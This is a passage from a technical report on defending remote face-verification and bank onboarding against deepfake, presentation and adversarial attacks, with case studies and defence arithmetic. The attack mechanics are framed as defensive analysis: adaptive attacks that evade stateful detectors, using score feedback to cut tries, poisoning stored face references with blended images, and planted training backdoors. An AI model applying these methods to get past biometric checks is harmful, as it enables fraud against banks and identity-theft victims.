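Providers often draw the links as a network, with applications as points and shared details as lines between them. This can connect two applications that have nothing in common, through a third that shares a phone with one and a card with the other. But a single weak detail, such as the address of a hostel, may join hundreds of strangers into what looks like a fraud ring. Careful providers therefore give rarer links more weight and don't count a chain of weak links as a strong one.

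Near-identical images can also help link applications. Two honest applicants rarely send selfies with the same curtain, shadow and tilt of the head. Software can reduce each image's background to a short list of numbers and compare it with those from recent images, which works even when the face has changed.

### Searching for the same face

A duplicate-face search compares a new selfie with every stored face and asks whether the person already has an account under another name. It uses the same matcher as the identity check, but a great many more times. If the database holds N faces and the matcher's false match rate is f, an honest newcomer gets N × f false matches on average, and the chance of at least one is

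1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

if the comparisons are independent. The table gives the average number of false matches per newcomer.

| Faces in the database | f = 1 in 1,000 | f = 1 in 1 million | f = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50 million | 50,000 | 50 | 0.5 |

A false match rate of 1 in 1,000 may be tolerable for comparing a selfie with one passport, but in a database of a million people it would match each applicant with about a thousand strangers. Even at a rate of 1 in a million, 63 percent of honest new applicants would match someone.

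At a false match rate of 1 in 100 million, the search looks usable for human review. Of 99,000 honest applicants, nearly 1,000 would still get a false match. If 300 of the 1,000 attackers reuse a face and the search finds 90 percent of them, it produces 270 correct alarms, about one in five of all alarms. But a stricter threshold also makes the matcher miss more true duplicates, especially when the two pictures differ in age or lighting. Relatives add to the false matches because they resemble each other more than random strangers do and often use the same bank.

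Searching a smaller set is often better. A fraudster who opens accounts in a batch will match other recent applicants, so a bank could compare each new applicant with the last 20,000 people instead of a million and cut false matches fifty-fold. Checking a whole database for duplicates is much harder. A million faces form about 500 billion pairs, and a matcher with a false match rate of 1 in 100 million would wrongly match about 5,000 of them.

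A match is also not yet a fraud. People change their names when they marry, and former customers come back.

### Forty-seven accounts at ABN AMRO

In the second case, unlike the first, a man succeeded in opening accounts and a court has ruled. Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) gives the prosecution's figure of 46 accounts, but the judgment in June put it at 47, as Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* reports. The Amsterdam court sentenced the man, who was 34, to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank more than €13,000.

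He got some of the identity documents by advertising a flat in Amsterdam and asking would-be tenants for copies. For some accounts he submitted a selfie that blended his own face with the face on the document. For others he pasted another photograph of the victim, from social media or a data leak, onto the document. For the rest he put the blended face on the document.

The bank's inquiry began in May 2025 with an "internal signal", according to Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*. A person or system at the bank had noticed an account whose passport showed a woman and whose selfie showed a man. An automated matcher or a clerk should have refused the application immediately by comparing the two pictures, without needing any account history. The bank's system accepted it for reasons that are not public.

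A history of earlier applications could have linked the other accounts. The judge observed that the people in the photographs had the same face shape, hair and beard growth as the defendant, and that the backgrounds showed places where he had stayed in Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. A search for matching backgrounds might have connected two applications as soon as he submitted the second from the same room.

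It is less clear that a duplicate-face search would have worked. Suppose unrelated faces have vectors at right angles, and a blend lies exactly halfway between the fraudster and his victim. The blend then has a similarity of 0.71 to the victim's portrait and passes at a threshold of 0.6. Two blends with different victims share only the fraudster's half, so their similarity is 0.5. A search at the bank's usual threshold would miss the pair, and the stricter threshold that large databases require would miss it by more. Real matchers don't follow this geometry exactly, but the example shows why an automatic search can miss a fraudster's face that a judge could recognise by looking at 47 pictures side by side. If he submitted his unaltered face with the doctored documents, a search could have matched those pictures much more easily.

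The police also found some of the accounts' email addresses on his phone. This connected the accounts after an arrest, but it doesn't show that the bank could have connected them through a device. Security.NL's *Rechtbank wil extra onderzoek naar oplichting van bank met deepfake-technologie* describes a written statement in which the defendant disputed what the phone proved. He claimed that he had known about the crimes only since late September 2025 and had downloaded the data through Telegram after that. In March the court ordered a further examination of the phone, and later convicted him.

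How much monitoring could have prevented depends mostly on when the accounts were opened, which is only partly known. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026) dates all 47 accounts to 2025 and the arrest to December of that year, seven months after the signal. If most were opened before May, linking the second application to the first would have prevented nearly all of them, and the inquiry came too late. If most were opened afterwards, the bank already had a sample of his work and failed to find the rest. He may also have had an accomplice. Blik op nieuws' *Man (38) verdacht van oplichting bank blijft langer vastzitten* reports that police later arrested a 38-year-old from Almere as a co-suspect, and a search for the first man's face would not find any accounts opened with the second man's.

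### After approval

Criminals used the ABN AMRO accounts to receive money from people tricked by callers posing as the bank's helpdesk, and to withdraw cash. In a similar case, Europa Press' *La Policía Nacional detiene en Murcia a un activo ciberdelincuente* reports that a suspect arrested in Murcia used online accounts in other people's names to receive money from his frauds, then moved it to his own accounts or withdrew it at cash machines.

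Monitoring how an account is used gives a bank a second chance to detect fraud, even by a money mule whose selfie was genuine. An account that receives several payments from strangers and is emptied within minutes is unlike an ordinary household account. The US Treasury's FinCEN listed similar warning signs in its 2024 alert on deepfake fraud, though each can have an innocent explanation. They include rapid transactions on a new account, large payments to gambling sites or cryptocurrency exchanges, and many rejected or reversed payments. Other signs are a device or location that doesn't fit the customer's documents, identity documents that contradict each other, and customers who refuse multi-factor authentication. Another is an applicant who blames technical glitches and asks to switch to another channel during a live check.

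Banks can also restrict new accounts before anything looks wrong, by capping transfers, delaying payments to new recipients, or sending the card only by post. These limits make fraud less profitable. If each attempt costs the attacker €20 and one in ten succeeds, each account he opens costs him €200 on average. He will carry on if he can take out €2,000 before the bank reacts, but if a new account can pay out only €150 in its first month, he loses money on average. Delaying payments also gives victims time to complain.

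A limit on new accounts also inconveniences honest customers, since many people open an account to pay a deposit that week. A bank can lift the limit early for customers who provide better evidence, such as a salary payment or a passport chip.

### Detecting a search in progress

Stateful detection compares the images submitted in different attempts, whereas attempt limits only count the attempts. An attacker who doesn't have the model's parameters has to search for an adversarial example by submitting many small variations of one image and learning from the results, so the queries resemble each other.

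Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a defence:

1. An encoder, a small neural network, turns each query into a short vector.
2. The provider stores the vectors of each account for a limited time.
3. For a new query q, it finds the k nearest earlier vectors from the same account and averages their distances:

   d(q) = (|E(q) − E(q₁)| + … + |E(q) − E(qₖ)|) / k

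4. If d(q) is below a threshold, it flags the query as part of an attack.
5. It bans the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker cannot tell which one gave him away.

With k = 3 and a threshold of 0.5, a query at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from its three nearest earlier queries triggers the alarm because the average distance, 0.3, is below the threshold, while a query at distances of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 passes because the average is 1.5.

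The encoder matters because comparing pixels directly is easy to fool. Rotating a picture by a degree or two changes thousands of pixel values but not its content. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on pairs of images. The training loss pulls together the vectors of two versions of the same picture and pushes apart those of different pictures until they are at least a set distance from each other.

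The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1 percent of the training images would trigger an alarm if they arrived in random order, and measured success by the number of accounts an attacker would lose before finding an adversarial example. Their images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. They acknowledge that the defence cannot detect an attack that sends no exploratory queries. The Hanyang attack on a commercial face service used one fixed batch of 100 images, so it also left no adaptive sequence to detect.

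### Honest retries look alike too

A random series of photographs of dogs and lorries is a poor model for the selfies people submit when opening a bank account. An applicant whose first selfie fails takes another a few seconds later, in the same chair and with the same phone. The two selfies are so similar that the encoder's output for the second resembles the next step of an attack. A threshold with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent on unrelated photographs could therefore flag nearly everyone who retries.

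Choosing a large k, so that an alarm requires many similar queries, protects a genuine user who submits a few similar selfies. But it also lets an attacker avoid detection by using each account for only a few queries. Pooling the queries of all accounts addresses this problem but makes false alarms more likely, because selfies taken for identity checks are all portraits at arm's length, and the provider now compares each with millions of others.

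Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, put a limit on what any such defence can achieve. An attacker adds random noise δ to an image, and the defence flags the result if its features lie within some distance of an earlier query's. They proved that

detection rate ≤ probability that |δ| ≤ (K / k) × M / (1 − false-alarm rate)

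Here M is the average distance between two honest queries, and K and k are the largest and smallest factors by which the feature extractor stretches the distance between images (this k is not the number of neighbours). To avoid flagging honest users, the defence has to keep its alarm distance small compared with the typical distance between their images, so an attacker can evade it by taking steps longer than the alarm distance.

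Suppose the extractor stretches all distances equally, so that K / k is 1, and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent. If honest images are 10 units apart on average, the right-hand side sets a step limit of 10.1. Noise with many entries has almost the same length every time, so if an attacker's steps measure 6, nearly all of them fall below the limit and the defence could detect up to 100 percent of them. If honest images are only 4 units apart on average, as retries in one room might be, the limit is 4.04 and the defence detects almost none of the attacker's steps.

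The bound is often loose. Real extractors stretch some differences much more than others, which raises K / k and may push the limit so high that it rules nothing out. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 10 percent also increases the limit on step length by only 11 percent. The experiments are more useful for choosing a threshold. Hooda and colleagues tested the feature extractors of two defences on up to a million photographs, and detecting more attack queries always meant more false alarms. Larger steps made this trade-off worse for the defender, although they also give the attacker less precise information about the model.

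For a bank, the attempt limit may make stateful detection largely unnecessary. The two attacks that later researchers used as benchmarks need at least 20,000 queries per image, even against a system with no defence. At three tries per identity, an attacker would need almost 7,000 stolen identities to make one adversarial selfie. The attacker would look for an easier place to practise, such as a trial account with the same vendor or another client with no limit. Vendors therefore have more reason than banks to use stateful detection, because they can see the queries of all their clients.

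### An adaptive attack and a reply

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) reports an attack that learns from a defence's refusals and raises attackers' success rate against recent stateful defences from almost 0 to almost 100 percent on several image datasets.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, answered in June with a two-phase defence. The first phase compares randomly chosen parts of each image with parts of earlier images, and rounds the pixel values with a secret random element, to make it harder for an attacker to work out what counts as similar. The second examines sequences of at least 15 similar queries and tests whether the model's confidence in its answer depends on what came before. It should during an attack, because each query builds on the last, but not for stills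 from a surveillance camera, which also look alike.

That second phase is the part that would be useful for a face check. For each of two datasets, Lee and colleagues built 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones, including sequences of camera stills. Their defence flagged every attack and none of the harmless sequences. An older defence called Blacklight, at its recommended settings, also flagged every attack, but it wrongly flagged 96 to 100 of the 100 camera sequences.

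However, an applicant who fails, unlike a surveillance camera, tries to improve the next image. She moves to the window, wipes the lens and takes off her glasses, and her scores rise from one try to the next. Her retries could therefore show the trend that the second phase treats as a sign of an attack. The minimum of 15 queries would keep her from being flagged if the provider analysed her attempts separately, but perhaps not if it pooled them with those of similar-looking applicants.

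Lee and colleagues also claim that the 2023 attack can defeat their defence only by adding so much noise that the result is useless. Their evidence is thin. In the discussion they write that the attack produces adversarial examples with heavy noise, but their table of results lists no successes. They tried two versions of the attack on 20 images from each dataset, with up to 50,000 queries per image. No successes in 20 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 percent.

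The noise measurement covers the attacker's queries during the search, not a finished image. The noise was about twice as strong as against Blacklight. In an identity check, nobody would look at those queries unless the system sent them to a reviewer, although noisy selfies might fail the liveness check.

The attack may also have been below full strength. In their tests against Blacklight, it never succeeded on CIFAR-10 and succeeded for 35 and 55 percent of the images on the other dataset, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported near-total success. The adaptive test also covered only the first phase, and none of the images were of faces. The new defence is probably harder to evade than Blacklight, but no one has yet tested it against an attacker who designs the search around both phases.

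### Drift alarms and late labels

A provider can also monitor its own system with a drift alarm, which goes off when the inputs or scores stop resembling those of an earlier period. If a liveness check processes 10,000 genuine users a day and has a BPCER of 1.5 percent, it flags an average of 150 of them a day, with a standard deviation of about 12. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off when the check flags more than 186 users in a day.

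If a new phone accounts for 5 percent of users and the check wrongly flags one in ten of them, the daily count of flags rises to about 193 and sets off the alarm. If a gang instead injects 100 stolen videos of real customers, the check accepts 98.5 percent of them, and the count rises by only one or two, which is too few to set off the alarm. Drift alarms are good for detecting when a system has begun to fail honest people or when attacks are failing in large numbers, but they don't detect attacks that succeed.

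Splitting the figures by phone model, country and document type makes smaller changes visible, since 100 extra sessions from one rare browser stand out. It also causes more false alarms. With 200 groups and the same limit of three standard deviations, chance alone would set off about two a week.

Banks learn late which applications were fraudulent. The victim of a stolen identity may discover an account in her name only when a debt collector writes to her. If 100 fraudulent accounts open in January and the bank has confirmed 20 of them by March, a model trained in March on the January data will learn to treat the other 80 as genuine. The latest month will also always seem to have little fraud. To compare months fairly, banks can count the fraud found in each month's accounts after the same period, such as 90 days. They can also have investigators examine a random sample of approved accounts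 without waiting for complaints. Some frauds are never discovered, which makes the total hard to estimate.

Late labels are a particular problem for one-class models. If a provider retrains such a model every month on the sessions it approved, each successful attack enters the training data as a normal session.

### How an attacker can corrupt stored faces

Some face login systems automatically update each customer's stored reference, because people age and change their hair. After accepting a selfie, the system might replace the reference with the average of the two. An attacker can use these updates to move the reference towards his own face.

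In the earlier toy example, the stranger fails because his face is 63.6 degrees from the customer's and the threshold of 0.6 corresponds to 53.1 degrees. Suppose he gets the system to accept one blended image that lies between the two faces, 40 degrees from the customer's. Averaging that image into the reference moves the reference 20 degrees towards his face. His face is now 43.6 degrees from the reference, with a similarity of 0.72, so he can log in without a fake. The customer's face is 20 degrees from the reference and scores 0.94, so she can still log in and has no reason to suspect anything.

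The remedy is to keep the first reference, ideally the signed portrait from a passport chip, and require every new selfie to match that too. The stranger is still 63.6 degrees from the original and fails. This loses some of the benefit of updating, because a customer's face changes over time and looks less like a ten-year-old portrait. The system can then ask her for a new document instead of updating its reference automatically.

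Lists of known fraudsters' faces have a similar weakness. If a fraudster injects a stolen video, the face in it is the victim's. If a bank then adds that face to a shared list, every institution using the list will refuse the victim when she next applies. Many of the ABN AMRO pictures blended the victim's face with the culprit's. Someone therefore has to decide whose face it is before adding it to a list.

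### What a provider may keep

All these methods work better when a provider stores more data and keeps it longer, but the law restricts both. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats biometric data used to identify people as a special category, which organisations may process only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent. They must also state the purpose and keep the data no longer than that purpose requires. A customer who agrees to have her selfie compared with her passport has not obviously agreed to have her face compared with every later applicant's. Illinois requires companies to destroy biometric identifiers once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first, although it exempts banks that fall under federal financial privacy law.

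Anti-money-laundering rules, by contrast, generally require banks in the EU and the United States to keep identification records for five years after a customer leaves. This duty covers records of how the bank identified the customer, but it doesn't automatically permit the bank to turn her photograph into a searchable vector.

Storing less detail helps somewhat. Chen and colleagues point out that short encodings take less space than whole images, and that storing users' queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks. But a face vector that is good enough to find duplicates is also good enough to identify someone, and people cannot change their faces after a leak as they can their passwords. Device identifiers and phone numbers are easier to protect. A provider can store them as codes computed with a secret key, which still match when the same device or number is used again but are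 of little use to a thief without the key.

How long to keep the data depends on the type of fraud. A burst of near-identical selfies shows up within an hour, so stateful detection can delete its records after a day or so. Linking accounts that one person opened over several months requires keeping records for that whole period, including those of every honest customer who applied. Sharing records between banks would reveal fraudsters who use each bank only once, but one bank's mistake could then lead all the others to suspect an innocent person.

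## Combining the defences in one system

A bank has to reach one decision on each application, however many checks it runs. The rule it uses to combine the results affects how many attackers get through and whether honest applicants, the bank or its staff bear the consequences of mistakes.

### Three ways to combine two checks

*Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) describes two ways to combine a liveness check and a matcher. In series, the liveness check runs first and passes on only the images it accepts, so the matcher processes fewer images. In parallel, both process the image at the same time and software merges their scores. A bank can also use a slower, stronger check only for doubtful cases.

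In series, the bank refuses anyone who fails either check. If the checks have APCERs A₁ and A₂ and BPCERs B₁ and B₂, and err independently of each other, the rates for the whole system are

APCER = A₁ × A₂

BPCER = B₁ + B₂ − B₁ × B₂

The subtraction avoids double-counting users whom both checks flag. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *t-EER*, derived the same formulas for a spoofing detector combined with a matcher. Most of the errors affect genuine users, because each added check flags some whom the other checks accepted.

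To merge the scores instead, software calculates a weighted sum

S = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂

and accepts the applicant if S is above a threshold. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means genuine, both weights are 0.5 and the threshold is 0.6. An honest applicant in a dark room might score 0.4 on liveness and 0.95 on a check of her camera. She passes with 0.675. An injected video of a real customer might score 0.99 on liveness and only 0.25 on the camera check, and it passes too, with 0.62. The bank therefore bears more of the errors, though it can limit them by also requiring a minimum score on each check.

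Merging scores works badly when one of them is unreliable. In *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems*, researchers at Amazon multiplied the scores of a presentation attack detector and a deepfake detector. On a collection of manipulated videos, the average error was 1.8 percent for the deepfake detector alone and 15.5 percent for the merged score. The presentation attack detector was hardly better than guessing on these videos, but its score counted as much as the deepfake detector's. A single model trained on both kinds of attack had an error of 1.1 percent.

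Under the third rule, the bank approves applicants who pass both checks, refuses those who fail both, and sends the rest to a stronger check with error rates A₃ and B₃:

APCER = A₁ × A₂ + (A₁ + A₂ − 2 × A₁ × A₂) × A₃

BPCER = B₁ × B₂ + (B₁ + B₂ − 2 × B₁ × B₂) × B₃

The expression in brackets is the share of cases where the two checks disagree. Here honest applicants mostly lose time, and the bank pays for the extra check.

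### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 people apply to a bank and 1,000 of them are attackers. The bank uses a camera check with an APCER of 10 percent and a BPCER of 14.6 percent, the figures for the loosest setting in *Virtual camera detection* (2025), the Verigram study. Its liveness check has SLIP's error rates, an APCER of 12.36 percent and a BPCER of 16.8 percent. These figures come from different datasets, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't predict a real system's performance.

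If the two checks err independently and the bank refuses anyone who fails either one, 1.236 percent of attacks get through, or about 12 of the 1,000. The checks also flag 28.9 percent of genuine users, or about 28,660 people. Only about 3 percent of flagged attempts are attacks.

| Result of the two checks | Attackers | Honest applicants | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the applicant | 789 | 2,430 | 24.5% |
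| Only one flags the applicant | 199 | 26,230 | 0.75% |
| Neither flags the applicant | 12 | 70,340 | 0.02% |

An applicant in the middle row, whom one check flags and the other passes, is slightly less likely to be an attacker than the average applicant, because the pass is stronger evidence than the flag. A bank that refuses everyone with a single flag turns away 26,230 honest people to stop 199 attackers.

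The next table compares the rules. It assumes that the stronger check, perhaps a passport chip and a new selfie, has an invented APCER of 2 percent and BPCER of 3 percent.

| Rule | Attackers who pass | Honest applicants refused | Honest applicants sent to the stronger check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if either check flags | 12 | 28,660 | 0 |
| Refuse only if both flag | 211 | 2,430 | 0 |
| Send disagreements to the stronger check | 16 | 3,220 | 26,230 |

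Refusing an applicant only when both checks flag them is a crude form of merging that reduces each score to pass or fail. The full scores carry more information, so merging them could do better than either of the first two rows. But to set the weights for merging, a developer needs both scores for the same applicants. As Kinnunen and colleagues point out, the series rule doesn't require such pairs, so two companies can supply the checks separately.

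The third rule does best here if the bank can give a quarter of its applicants a second check. Better first checks would make that share much smaller.

False alarms on honest applicants are probably not independent either, because an old phone can trigger both checks. If the liveness check flagged everyone the camera check flagged, the total would fall from 28,660 to about 16,630, but the same people would fail every time.

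### When the checks look for different attacks

Multiplying the two APCERs assumes that each check performs as published against every attack. But Verigram tested its detector on virtual cameras, and SLIP's figures are for printed photos and replayed videos. A printed photo held up to a real phone involves no virtual camera, so it passes the camera check as often as a genuine user does, 85.4 percent of the time.

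A stolen video of a real customer has the same advantage against the liveness check. When the Amazon researchers replayed genuine selfies to three liveness models, the models accepted 93 to 99 percent of them.

Suppose the 1,000 attacks follow the mix in Persona's data, with 860 presentation attacks and 140 injections, and that all the injections are videos of real people. The camera check lets through 85.4 percent of the presentation attacks, and the liveness check lets through 12.36 percent of those, leaving 91. The camera check lets through 10 percent of the injections, and the liveness check lets through 83.2 percent of those, leaving 12. The total is about 102, more than eight times the first estimate, even though no attacker has adapted to the defences.

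A matcher adds little protection against someone holding up a photograph of the victim, so Kinnunen and colleagues use its error rate on spoofs in their formula rather than its rate on strangers. They also cite earlier work in which the liveness check that performed best alone did not always protect the matcher best.

### Attackers who prepare for both checks

Even when both checks cover the same attack, their errors may not be independent. The share of attacks that pass both is

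A₁ × (share of those attacks that also pass the second check)

If the two checks fail independently, 12.36 percent of the attacks that pass the camera check also pass the liveness check, so 12 attacks get through both. If half of them pass the liveness check, 50 get through. If all of them do, 100 get through, which is the maximum as long as both published APCERs hold.

Differences in attackers' skill alone can create such dependence. Suppose a system runs two checks on 1,000 attacks. Of these, 900 come from careless attackers, who pass each check 5 percent of the time, and 100 come from skilled attackers, who pass each check 55 percent of the time. Each check then has an APCER of 10 percent. Multiplying the two rates predicts that 10 attacks pass both checks, but the actual number is more than 30, nearly all from the skilled group. An adaptive attacker makes this worse by preparing one image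 to pass both checks.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*, tested how well that works on 1,000 pairs of images. They counted how often altered pictures of spoofs passed as the chosen victim with three matchers, as a live person with two liveness models, or as both with a matcher and a liveness model together. When the liveness models were used alone, IADG accepted 94.4 percent of the pictures and AMEL accepted 41.0 percent. The table gives the other success rates in percent.

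| Matcher | Matcher alone | Matcher and IADG | Matcher and AMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 29.1 |
| IRSE50 | 55.7 | 53.2 | 27.0 |
| FaceNet | 57.5 | 55.6 | 26.8 |

Eight earlier attacks, which did not target both kinds of model at once, fooled the matchers 21 to 44 percent of the time but got past a matcher and a liveness model together at most 1.5 percent of the time. A bank that tested its system only against those attacks would have thought the combination very safe.

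The joint success rates are only slightly higher than independence would predict. For IR152 and AMEL, the predicted rate is 61.3 percent times 41.0 percent, or 25.1 percent, and the measured rate was 29.1 percent. So the bank's main problem is that the attacker raised his chances against both checks at once, which made the old APCERs useless.

Adversarially robust matchers did not help. On their own they accepted between 63 and 74 percent of the pictures, and with a liveness model the average acceptance rate was 49.3 percent.

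The AMEL results are probably a better guide to real attacks than the IADG results. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues used IADG as the attacker's substitute model and AMEL as the target. If they did the same in the main test, the 94.4 percent result for IADG comes from attacking a liveness model the attacker already had. All the targets were research models, and a real attacker would still have to get the picture past a camera check and stay within any limit on attempts.

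Those other checks are useful because they rely on different evidence. Two neural networks that examine the same selfie share a weakness because an attacker can change its pixels to fool both. Changing the pixels doesn't alter the signature on a passport chip or erase the record that someone has already used the same phone to apply under another name.

### What each defence catches

The ratings below are rough judgements based on published tests and known cases. "Adversarial training" is used in the strict sense, which excludes ordinary training on labelled photos, screens and masks, though ordinary training usually catches familiar versions of those attacks. "Anomaly detection" includes checks of the camera and device.

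| Attack | Adversarial training | Anomaly detection | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo, screen or mask | Not caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught, if the attacker repeats it |
| Injected video of a real customer | Not caught | Sometimes caught, from camera or device signals | Sometimes caught |
| Injected face swap or synthetic face | Not caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught |
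| Forged document | Not caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught, if the attacker reuses a template or device |
| Morphed portrait in a genuine passport | Not caught | Sometimes caught | Not caught at first use |
| Adversarial example of a familiar kind | Usually caught on familiar data | Sometimes caught | Usually caught if it takes many queries |
| Adversarial example designed for the defence | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Usually caught if it takes many queries |
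| Genuine person who lends their identity | Not caught | Not caught | Sometimes caught, mostly after the account opens |

The table lists "usually caught" only for adversarial examples, which are probably the rarest of these attacks. Monitoring has the fewest gaps, but it often works only after the attacker has succeeded at least once.

People who lend their identity, the last row, can account for more successful attacks than all the other rows combined. In the worked example, they would pass both checks 71 percent of the time, as often as other genuine users do. If 100 of the 1,000 attackers were lending their identity, 71 of them would get through, compared with about 11 of the other 900. Better image checks would let slightly more of them through, because a lower BPCER means that the checks reject fewer real faces.

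### How good human reviewers are

A bank that doesn't want to refuse 28,660 honest people can have staff review every flagged application. At five minutes each, the 29,650 reviews would take about 2,470 hours.

People are not very good at matching faces to photographs. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else. In further tests they did no better than students or the general public. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to their length of service or training. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* cites error rates of 10 to 20 percent even for good photographs taken on the same day.

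If reviewers accepted 14 percent of the 988 flagged attackers, 138 would get in, along with the 12 the checks had missed. If reviewers wrongly refused 5 percent of the flagged honest applicants, they would turn away about 1,430 people instead of 28,660. Review at these error rates is probably still worthwhile, but it lets through over ten times as many attackers as automatic refusal.

Reviewers may also miss the same cases as the software. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces. Most of the pairs were strangers whom commercial matchers had wrongly judged to be the same person. The volunteers caught some of these errors, but were less likely to catch those made at a stricter threshold. A likely reason is that a strict matcher confuses only people who look very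 alike, and they look alike to humans too. A bank that tightens its matcher should therefore expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of the remaining false matches.

Edakoth and colleagues chose particularly difficult pairs, so their results are close to a worst case. They also found that reviewers caught more errors from some matchers than from others, although all four were similarly accurate. A bank choosing between two equally accurate products could reasonably prefer the one whose errors its staff catch more often.

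Reviewing a list of possible duplicates is harder than comparing a single pair. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports that passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day made errors on about half the lists in a test, and did no better than untrained students.

Fake faces are a different problem, because the face may match the passport perfectly. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, found only nine earlier studies that measured how well people recognise photorealistic fake faces, and untrained people often performed close to chance. In their experiment, 524 people judged images from five generators. Accuracy varied by generator, and images from newer generators were not always harder to spot. Training people to look for visible flaws helped in most conditions, especially when it covered a particular generator's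 flaws. The researchers found no significant decline among the 342 people they tested again five months later.

Videos aren't much easier to judge. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people judged videos, learned the right answers and then judged the same videos again. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 68 percent on one collection and from 60 to 68 percent on another, but they also changed 18 to 20 percent of their initially correct answers to wrong ones, and were more confident than their accuracy justified. Since they had already seen the videos, the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

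These results suggest giving reviewers evidence that the software hasn't used, because a reviewer who sees only a selfie and a passport portrait repeats the matcher's job and may do it worse. If reviewers can also see the last five applications from the same phone, for example, they may notice that all five show the same kitchen.

### Repairing the system after a new attack

When an attack gets past every check, the provider has to change the system. The repair usually goes like this:

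1. Monitoring or a customer's complaint reveals a group of suspicious accounts.
2. Analysts examine the recordings and label each session as an attack or as genuine.
3. Engineers add the labelled sessions to the training data, retrain the models and test them on old and new attacks.
4. They set new thresholds, release the models and watch the results.

An attack can continue while the provider detects it and retrains the model. Suppose a gang opens ten accounts a day, and the provider needs 30 days to notice, five to label the sessions and 20 to retrain and test. By then the gang has opened 550 accounts. The provider can stop up to 200 of them with a temporary rule that sends every application from the gang's type of emulator to a stronger check as soon as the analysts finish labelling. The rule also delays honest people who match it, so it should expire once the new model is running.

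Labelling errors can be more serious than they look because attackers are rare. If the provider used the reviewers' decisions from the worked example as labels, 138 attacks would enter the training data as genuine sessions. About 1,430 honest applicants would enter it as attackers, alongside 850 real attackers. Almost two-thirds of the sessions labelled as attacks would come from honest people, and the retrained model would learn to flag similar applicants. Analysts should therefore label a session as an attack only on firm evidence, such as a victim's complaint, and leave uncertain cases out.

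Attackers also supply some of the training data. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* warns of hidden backdoors, in which planted training samples make a model fail whenever a particular signal appears. Sessions from unknown applicants are an obvious place to plant such samples.

A model can also forget old attacks if engineers train it only on new ones. The Amazon tests show how large the loss could be. A detector trained on presentation attacks had an average error of 0.7 percent on further attacks from the same collection, whereas one trained only on deepfakes had 43.3 percent. A model trained on both had 1.7 percent, so keeping the old data did not entirely prevent a loss. The provider should keep samples of every past attack, as far as privacy law allows, and compare the APCER for each type before and after retraining, because an average over all types could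 hide a renewed weakness to one of them, such as printed photos.

A retrained model may give the same selfie a different score, so the old thresholds no longer apply. The provider can use recent genuine selfies to set new ones that keep the BPCER the same. It can also run the new model on live applications for a week without using its decisions, and review the cases where the old and new models disagree.

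### What to tell a rejected applicant

Feedback that helps honest applicants can also help attackers. The Amazon researchers simulated an attacker who could query a liveness model and see its score. For the CDCN model, the APCER rose from 11.2 percent to 36.1 percent after one query and 62.3 percent after 1,000. For another model, SAFAS, it rose only from 15.1 percent to 22.9 percent after 1,000 queries. The risk of revealing scores evidently depends on the model, and a bank may not know how vulnerable its own model is.

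Telling an applicant which check he failed can also help an attacker. With the APCERs in the worked example, an attacker making random, independent changes would need about 81 tries on average to pass both checks at once. If he learns the result of each check separately, and can keep what works for one while he changes the rest, he needs about ten tries for the camera check and eight for the liveness check, or 18 in all.

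A reasonable compromise is to give detailed advice about image quality and very little about fraud. Before applicants submit a picture, the app can tell all of them if it is too dark or if glare covers the date of birth. After a refusal, it can show the same message whichever security check flagged the applicant, and offer another way to verify their identity. Staff who handle appeals can see the full reasons. Some applicants will still get an unhelpful answer, such as a person whose ordinary webcam behaves like a virtual one. EU data protection law gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions.

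### Fallback routes and account recovery

Everyone whom the checks wrongly refuse needs another way to prove who they are. So do customers who lose their phone or whose passport has no readable chip. An attacker can use these routes too, and will choose the easiest. His chance of success is therefore roughly

highest of (main route, phone support, account recovery, branch visit)

If the main route lets through 1.2 percent of attacks and the phone line lets through 20 percent, halving the first figure makes almost no difference to an attacker who knows about the phone line. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* makes a similar point with Liebig's law of the minimum, that the weakest module determines the security of the whole system. This holds when an attacker can choose between routes, but not when he has to pass several checks in a row, because adding a weak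 check doesn't make the others easier to beat.

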